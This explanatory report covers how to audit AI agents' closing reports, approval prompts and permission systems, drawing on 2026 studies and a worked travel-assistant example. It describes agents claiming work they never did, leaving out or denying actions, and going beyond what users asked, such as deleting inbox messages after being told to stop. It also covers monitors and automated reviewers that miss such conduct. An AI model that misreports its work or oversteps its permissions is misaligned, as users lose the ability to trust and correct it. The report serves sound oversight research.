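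In older automation, an engineer decided what a control-room display would measure and show, although the display could still be badly designed or broken. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that theories of trust in automation, including Lee and See's, assume displays designed in this way. A language-model agent instead writes its own account, using the same process that chose its actions, and nobody has fixed what the account must contain. If the assistant wrongly concludes that it has moved the hotel booking, it will probably also tell the user that it has.

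### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what coding agents wrote before and after their work with logs of the agents' actions. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions. The software surrounding the agents logged all 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

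They turned the plan (*P*), the log (*L*) and the self-report (*R*) into sequences of steps. *LCS* is the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed (the length of their longest common subsequence). Vertical bars denote the number of steps in a sequence.

divergence = 1 − *LCS*(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions) / |*L*|

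repair = *LCS*(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − *LCS*(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

In an invented session with the travel assistant, the three records might look like this:

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | Check the calendar, book the new flight, cancel the old flight, change the hotel |
| Log | Search fares, cancel the old flight, book the new flight, change the hotel, email the client, store a preference |
| Self-report | Checked the calendar, booked the new flight, changed the hotel |

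The plan and the log share at most two steps in the same order, such as booking the flight and changing the hotel, so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The report mentions two of the six logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. All three reported steps appear in the plan in that order, but only two appear in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than what happened. In this session, the assistant reported a calendar check that it had planned but never made.

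The study's own sequences were less detailed, with only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so editing the wrong file looked the same as editing the right one.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, meaning reports mentioned about one action in eleven. In the 2,646 sessions with a recognisable plan, divergence from the plan averaged 0.36, and agents skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers who treat the plan as a record of the work, as some of those interviewed in 2025 did, will therefore often be wrong.

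The omission figure overstates the problem because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even "I updated all twelve files" counts as one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so such a report cannot score below 0.93 (1 − 4/59), however well the agent writes it. Users also wouldn't want a report that listed all 59 actions, most of which were opening files. Since a summary has to leave out most actions, an auditor should check which ones it omits.

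Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports followed the log when agents kept to their plans, but tended to look more like the plan when agents abandoned most of it.

Some of this pattern follows from the formulas. If the log contains the entire plan in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan are also in the log, and repair cannot be positive. The positive values at high divergence are still concerning, because a user could mistake the outline of an abandoned plan for an account of finished work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer intent to deceive. The model may be using the plan as an outline when it writes the summary.

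### An automated judge that accepted too much

To check whether the claims in the reports were true, the researchers first matched them to the log by file name or command. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported the claims that this matching could not settle. To check the model's decisions, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims, but the hand coding supported only 36. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected only seven that the hand coding supported. In one claim that the hand coding rejected, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal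 to merge code changes) that it had never created.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. Their report of the failed check is useful to auditors, who will be tempted to automate the same step. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a possible cause of the failure. Language models that judge agents' work tend to treat surface features, such as a long and complex series of actions, as evidence of success.

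### Claiming work that was never done

A more reliable method is to check the tool records to see whether the agent did the work before looking at what it claimed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for every model to take in at once, and all the tools worked. In the prompts, the researchers asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

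A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could see how the unread files affected the user.

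| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

The agents that reported a gap in their checking missed the most defects, partly because such reports were more common in the proof review, where defects were hard to find. But their users knew that someone still had to check what the agents had not.

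Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models in the same family reported incomplete reviews no more accurately. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. In another experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents or forbade it. Delegation made reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, each model failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs.

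These rates do not apply to ordinary errands. The researchers made the jobs large and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. This fits their suggested but untested explanation that training rewards reports that look successful. If so, an agent learns nothing bad from easy tasks, where it does the work it claims to have done, but on a tedious task, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Reports from the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

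### False claims in everyday use

For more typical work, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) returned to the SWE-chat sessions in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One researcher compared 435 reports with the preceding records, and a second verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). This study and the omission study are not independent, because both use sessions from the same collection. The developers in that collection had chosen to log their sessions and work in public.

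To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the changes had not reached the requested place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending tasks, when the folder held ten |
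| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check concerned an older version |

The "Done" case shows that a report can be misleading even when most of the work was done. A developer wanted an existing pull request updated. The agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, which the pull request was tracking. The developer noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent then needed several attempts to find its mistake.

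Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out a challenged claim, and the agents' median recorded working time was about six minutes. These figures and the table of categories don't include problems that nobody noticed.

Agents that handle bookings and customer service make false claims too. Advani examined 9,876 attempts at airline, retail and telecom tasks by eight families of models. Where only the agent could act on the system, it claimed success in 44% to 52% of the tasks it failed. In a setting where a simulated user could also check the system's state, it did so in 3% of the tasks it failed. The settings differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the system.

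The error may also spread before the user reads anything. In a flight-booking case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent twice described a page it had not looked at. It then added both flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete, though it had never seen a confirmation. The calendar entries would have looked like independent evidence that the flights existed.

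### Honesty instructions and structured records

Agents can often identify a gap when someone asks about it, yet leave it out of an ordinary report. Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with logs in which an agent made a narrow query and then a broader one that never returned results. The user then asked something that only the broader query could answer. For the travel assistant, this would mean receiving Tuesday's fares, never receiving the rest of the week's, and then being asked for the cheapest flight of the week.

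*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) reports that in that study, GPT-5.5 recognised the missing data in every log when the researchers asked about it directly. In its ordinary reports, it never told the user that the question could not yet be answered. It ignored the gap in 59% of them, and in the other 41% it mentioned the gap as a caveat but still answered from the old data. Adding "Be honest in your response" raised the share with a caveat to 98%, but the model still answered from the old data every time. The same instruction substantially increased disclosure in most of the study's other scenarios.

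Rocchia repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 logs, each paired with a version in which the query did return. The honesty instruction had a similar effect. Reports that ignored the gap fell from 73 to 9, those with a caveat rose from 25 to 83, and those that declined to answer from the old data rose from 2 to 8. An automated judge assigned these categories, and a human check did not support using it to identify reports that declined to answer.

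Rocchia also asked for a structured record alongside the answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In a first run, 29% of these records included the fact that the query had not returned, compared with 5% of simpler records without that section. But 71% listed nothing as unresolved. A second run gave almost the same results, and none of its records included a gap that the answer had left out. A field labelled "unresolved issues: none" can therefore be worse than no field, because it makes a missed problem look as if it had been checked for. The experiment used one model and one scenario, and Rocchia had designed the record format being tested.

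Because models answer a direct question more candidly than a general request, vendors could have the software ask the model whether any request is still waiting for a result before it shows the closing message. The software could instead check the log for unanswered requests, a method that does not depend on the model's honesty. Auditors should avoid such direct questions when they test a product, because ordinary users won't ask them and the answers will make the product look more candid than it is.

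### Reports tied to evidence

Giving an agent its own log before it writes its report is not enough to make the report reliable. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes tests in which agents had acted without permission and then asked for it as if the action were still pending. Inserting the true log lowered the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. Showing evidence to the user or a separate checker is more promising.

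A product can link each claim in its report to the log entry behind it. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a program that runs beside an unmodified agent, records its messages, actions and files, and connects the agent's claims to the work and checks that support them. Linking "changed the hotel" to an action is fairly simple. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a claim about an outcome, such as "the hotel is confirmed", needs a link to the action that verified it, and often there isn't one. An interface could mark such claims as unverified. Yang and colleagues propose that the report should state what the agent checked, under what conditions, and what remains to be checked. For a hotel change, that might be "The hotel's site accepted the new dates; I have not received a confirmation."

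Another remedy is a receipt for each consequential action. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model requests an action, but the surrounding software performs it and signs a record containing the tool's name, the time and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for an email it never sent. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) adds fields an auditor would want, including whom the agent acted for, who approved the action and whether it succeeded.

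How far users can rely on a signed receipt depends on who signs it. The first scheme uses a single secret key to sign and check receipts, so it guards against the model's mistakes but not against a vendor changing the record. AARM requires signatures that outsiders can check with a public key. Even then, if the hotel's site confirms 17 March but saves 17 April, the vendor's software will sign a receipt for 17 March. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request attest to it. This gives users evidence that the vendor doesn't control, but only if hotels and airlines take part.

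Receipts can also be as numerous as log entries, so someone or something has to pick out the important ones. A monitor, a second program that reads the log, can do this by pointing out what the user should check. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra and gave it their categories of false claims. It found 87% of the claims they had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Without the categories, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Better instructions evidently help, though these scores depend on the researchers' own annotations.

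Finding decisions that an agent never mentioned is harder. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something, with the objection removed. Each model had to identify the decision that most needed the user's attention and cite one or two log entries as evidence. Given the raw log, the models cited at least one correct entry in 34% to 55% of the sessions. When software first grouped the log into requests, actions and responses, all eight improved, and the range rose to 37% to 61%.

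Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed only because they reused stored responses. Codex disclosed this only with the monitor, and the same was true of the key problem in each of the other four tasks. These five selected cases show what such a monitor can catch but don't measure how often it will. The monitor's citations are valuable even when it is wrong, because the user can check the cited log entry.

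### Are most omissions harmless?

Vendors can reasonably reply that users don't care about most of what a report leaves out. In the SWE-chat sessions, only 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. People also often notice serious damage without being told. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of agents harming users' files and found that 83% of users had noticed at once, among the reports where this was known.

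This reply addresses a high omission score, but not the omission of an action that matters. The 1,148 irreversible commands amount to about one for every five sessions, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not measure how often reports mentioned them. Their pattern was designed for code and would not count an email to a client. In the study of damaged files, 10% of users noticed the damage only later and 8% remained unaware of it. The true share of unaware users is probably higher, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

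Agents don't reliably report what is important, either. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file took the place of a trusted software library and ran its own code. That code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded that it had.

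At least one vendor has treated a model's poor reporting to users as a reason not to release it. Ray (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Fayyazi and colleagues recount that OpenAI's head of safety systems named "how it communicates back to the user" among the model's shortcomings.

### How to test disclosure

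Auditors should start from the action log instead of the product's report, because a missing action is hard to notice in a message that reads well. Before any run, they decide which kinds of action are consequential. For the travel assistant, these would include spending money, cancelling something, contacting another person, sharing or storing personal information, and anything irreversible. After the run, they list every such action in the log and compare the list with records from the airline, hotel and email account. If the vendor provides no log, they have to rely on those outside records alone. For each action, they then check whether the product disclosed it, whether the disclosure was correct, and whether the user could still do something about it.

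Under the standard in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent may act on an assumption if it has seen that the assumption is true, if the user has settled the matter, or if it tells the user while the action can still be undone. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and the search reports two reservations but displays only one. The agent could cancel the displayed one and mention the other afterwards, but only if the airline can restore the cancelled booking.

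In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, many older agents did not meet this standard. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of them, 12 acted despite the second record, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo function may therefore make agents more likely to act without making them more likely to tell the user. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second reservation every time and never cancelled. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they cancelled in at least 93% of runs. An agent cannot disclose a record that its tools do not show it, which is another reason to check the airline's records.

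For the five actions of the original trip, the result of an audit might look like this:

| Action in the log | Disclosed? | Correctly? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the old flight | Yes | Yes | No, the airline had resold the seat |
| Booked the new flight | Yes | Yes | Yes, the user could cancel free of charge until midnight |
| Changed the hotel dates | Yes | No, the hotel had not yet confirmed | Yes |
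| Emailed the client | No | – | – |
| Stored the morning preference | No | – | – |

The omission rate is 40%, but only one of the five actions passes all three checks. The auditors should also look for a log entry behind every claim in the report, since the assistant may describe a calendar check that never took place. If a language model matches the report to the log, people need to check a sample of its decisions, particularly the claims it accepts.

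Auditors should include planted failures and pending actions in some test runs. In one *HINTBench* (2026) case, the email server returns an error and the agent tells the user that everyone has received the message. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) covers bookings that are still pending. The first request returns an unclear status such as "submitted". The booking has gone through in only one of the test's two versions, and the agent can find out by listing the traveller's bookings. The benchmark scores the final state and the report separately, so an agent that broke the task's rules gets no credit for a confident message that happened to be right about the booking. Auditors can also add a long, dull task, such as comparing 60 hotels, and count how many the assistant opened before it called one the cheapest.

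Even a complete and accurate closing message would come too late for the user to stop the flight cancellation or the email to the client, so the user depends on the approval prompt to learn of those two actions in time.

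## Do approval prompts give users control?

An approval prompt gives users control only if they refuse the requests they should refuse. In three experiments from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of bad requests. Paid testers in a coding study refused the smallest share, and people whose prompts explained how an action related to earlier steps refused the largest.

### Four ways to share control

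| Method | On the business trip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The assistant asks before each of its five actions | Trivial and serious requests look alike |
| Standing permissions | The user allows free hotel changes and asks to see every email to someone outside the company | The user has to foresee what will come up |
| Automated reviewer | A second model compares each action with the user's request, lets the hotel change through and blocks the email | The reviewer may misjudge what the user agreed to |
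| Pause, stop or takeover | The user sees the assistant choosing a late flight, pauses it and picks another | The user has to be watching |

Most products combine several of these. An instruction typed into the chat does not count as a standing permission, because nothing enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

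### Constant questions or a hidden reviewer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. They also tried five commercial agents (Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex) in late May and early June 2026. These agents tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave the decision to a model that users could barely inspect or control.

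ChatGPT asked users to approve every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking. Codex users could turn on an automated reviewer to handle approvals, but it then did so for every tool in the session.

Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but an auditor who read only the settings page would have recorded that the approval prompt worked.

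They also found that users of Claude Cowork could not withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

Twelve of the 21 research proposals enforce permissions with ordinary code, which is more predictable than a model's judgment. But none combines this with precisely defined rules and little work for the user, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

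### What people do with frequent prompts

Software practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions and 48% said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed requests, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

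Seventy-seven per cent of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected. Almost all were comfortable granting read-only access, but 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. Interviewees blamed deadlines and the number of requests when they checked less carefully. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent.

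According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

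The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who get through that many prompts may already be quicker to click. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Even so, the prompts failed to stop an obviously dangerous command about six times out of seven, so they offered very little protection.

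### Rules that lead back to prompts

Standing permissions should reduce prompts by settling some decisions in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were needed for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them. Those seven included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

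The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, allowed eight and referred ten to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
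|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules let through the most overreaching actions. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The difference from asking users to approve every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

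Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Leaving that action out lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains. Yan cannot explain why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they felt the rules already protected them, although they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups.

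The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

The four categories were probably too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked a ride to the airport that the user had requested, while "always allow" would have permitted the lounge pass purchase. Narrower rules, like the one for free hotel changes, would avoid this. Participants also could not know, when they wrote their rules, that every private-data action in the experiment would be an overreach. "Never" would have blocked nothing they wanted, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

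Developers often write permission rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules allowed practically any command.

A rule also works only if the software correctly identifies the actions it covers. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort agents' tools into categories using their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because most of the model's mistakes were high-confidence.

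### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, since developers can usually reverse them with version control. A reviewing model checks the rest. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't.

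If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In the business trip example, it might identify that cancelling the flight is irreversible and costs $80, but still treat "move my trip" as permission.

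In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a person who is already answering a stream of prompts to the reviewer's check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the company gains if customers let agents run for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't work, but points to the 11% of commands that the reviewer let through and asks for more independent confirmation. Yan cites a separate stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

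Auditors will encounter automated reviewers more often, because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auditors should check what happens when the reviewer refers an action to the user, because even a good reviewer can't prevent a mistake if the user approves the action carelessly. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to users, who approved 46% of them.

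### Watching and stopping

A stop button lets users act on problems that no prompt or rule anticipated. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of survey respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their visitors, people who supervised a web agent fell for the manipulation less often in 14 of 16 tasks, often by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is safe but leaves the work unfinished. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they missed some manipulative designs.

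Recognizing when to intervene is a bigger problem for users than having a way to do it. Chen and colleagues had 48 participants oversee computer-use agents on live websites, using four strategies that differed in how users divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' ability to step in once such an action was visible did not improve as much. Whether users stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed.

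The travel assistant's user might see "Cancelling flight" and not realize anything is wrong, because the screen doesn't mention that the new flight has sold out. A pause button is far more useful if the product also alerts users when pausing matters.

### When a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence

Some approval requests that a user should reject look harmless even to a careful reader. Suppose the user tells the assistant to give the client the new date and nothing else. The assistant prepares a file called itinerary.pdf and copies in the week's calendar, including a meeting with a rival customer. Several steps later it asks, "Send itinerary.pdf to the client?" The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction, only because of what the assistant put in it earlier.

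Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose prompts that show the consequence of the whole sequence. The surrounding software records where each file's contents may have come from. If *L*(*x*) is the set of sources behind a file *x*, and the agent writes a new file *z* after reading *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>, then

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>).

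The software labels the new file with all the sources of everything the agent read to make it. The label may include a source from which the agent copied nothing, but it won't omit a sensitive one.

The prompt then shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a short explanation of how they are connected, such as "This file includes entries from your calendar. Sending it would give them to the client." Users can open the log entries that support the explanation. If the record is incomplete, the software reports the gap instead of treating the action as safe.

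Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
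| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones with the consequence prompt than with the short description. Their *d*′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, with refusals of unsafe requests counted as hits and refusals of legitimate ones as false alarms. They also became somewhat more likely to refuse in general.

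Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. Between the last two prompts, unsafe approvals fell by an adjusted 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt. Such prompts also take about 33 seconds each, so asking about all five actions of the business trip would take nearly three minutes. A product should therefore save them for actions with serious consequences.

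The same software can block actions without anyone's approval. In tests with two small models, this reduced the number of unsafe actions carried out in 120 runs from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the software had information about only part of what the agent had done, completion of legitimate tasks fell further, to 77%.

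### The case for keeping prompts

Supporters of approval prompts can accept nearly all of this evidence and blame the way products use the prompts. Some decisions belong to the user however good the reviewer is, because only the user knows, for example, whether a client should hear about a change today. Participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, wanted agents to explain hard-to-undo actions and ask for confirmation before taking them, with options to modify or stop them. Blind users may find it particularly difficult to check a screen afterwards.

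Four conditions make a prompt more likely to work. It should be rare, because users refused less often as they saw more prompts. It should be specific. Hossain and colleagues found that adding the exact details of the action reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43%. It has to appear before the agent commits to anything. Finally, users must have a useful alternative to approving, or they will approve to get their task finished.

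A prompt that meets these conditions might read: "Cancel your 10 March flight? The fee is $80 and you can't get this seat back. I am holding a seat on 17 March for $240 until 3 p.m." The buttons could be "Cancel the old flight" and "Keep it and show me other options".

Claude Code's data offer some support. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and also leave more to personal preference, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to rarity. It does suggest that the same people who click through routine prompts will object when they have a real choice.

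Approval prompts can also shift blame onto users. The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that users can intervene meaningfully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have enough control to act in time. If these conditions aren't met, companies risk turning users into "liability sponges", who absorb responsibility for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

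### How to test control

Auditors should count the prompts in a typical task and compare them with the action log. Suppose the travel assistant shows 12 prompts while arranging a trip that involves five consequential actions, and three of those prompts each cover one of the five. Only a quarter of the prompts concern anything important, and two important actions happen without a prompt. Auditors need both figures because a vendor can reduce the number of prompts just by asking about fewer actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This shows that users are interrupted less often, but not whether the remaining prompts are the right ones.

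**Refusal of planted bad requests.** The auditors replace one genuine request with a bad one and record whether participants refuse it. Some participants see it early, and others see it after dozens of routine prompts. As in other planted-error tests, the auditors also count false alarms (refusals of legitimate requests). If the product has an automated reviewer, they should run the same requests through it and note which ones reach the user.

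One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. Few prompts let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out its result.

For the travel assistant, the tester refuses permission to email the client, then checks whether the product notifies the client of the change anyway, perhaps through an updated calendar invitation. The tester should also approve a $240 fare, then raise it to $310 before payment. The product should ask for approval again, because the user never agreed to the higher price.

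Auditors should also test permissions, and Michael and Roesner's procedure is easy to reuse. The auditor sets up a new account, grants one permission, tries the same task under every available setting, then revokes the permission and tries again. Claude Cowork's behaviour shows why auditors should do the last step in an old session as well as a new one.

**What happens to work in progress.** Pressing stop at different moments reveals different faults.

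| When the tester presses stop | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| Before the first booking change | Begin no further action, including any it has passed to a helper agent |
| While the airline is processing the new booking | Find out whether the booking went through and tell the user |
| After cancelling the old flight but before booking the new one | Warn the user that they now have no flight |
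| After the user has taken over and chosen a hotel | Keep the user's choice when the assistant resumes |

The testers should watch the airline, hotel and email accounts for several minutes after each stop, because an action already under way may still finish. In the third case, even a stop button that works perfectly leaves the user worse off than finishing the task or never starting it, unless the product can restore the old booking.

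## Can users undo what the product did?

Users can often undo an agent's changes to their own files if the software saved a copy first. They can rarely undo anything another person or company has already acted on, such as a cancelled booking after the airline has resold the seat. Some undo functions also leave out changes they could have covered.

### The case for acting first

Approval prompts make people judge an action before they can see its effects, and people who see many prompts refuse fewer of them. Supporters of undo would let the agent act and have the user review the result. The travel assistant could rearrange the user's calendar without asking, then show the new week beside the old one, so the user would make one decision instead of ten. In Horvitz's terms, a working undo lowers the harm of a wrong guess, so the assistant can reasonably act on less certain guesses.

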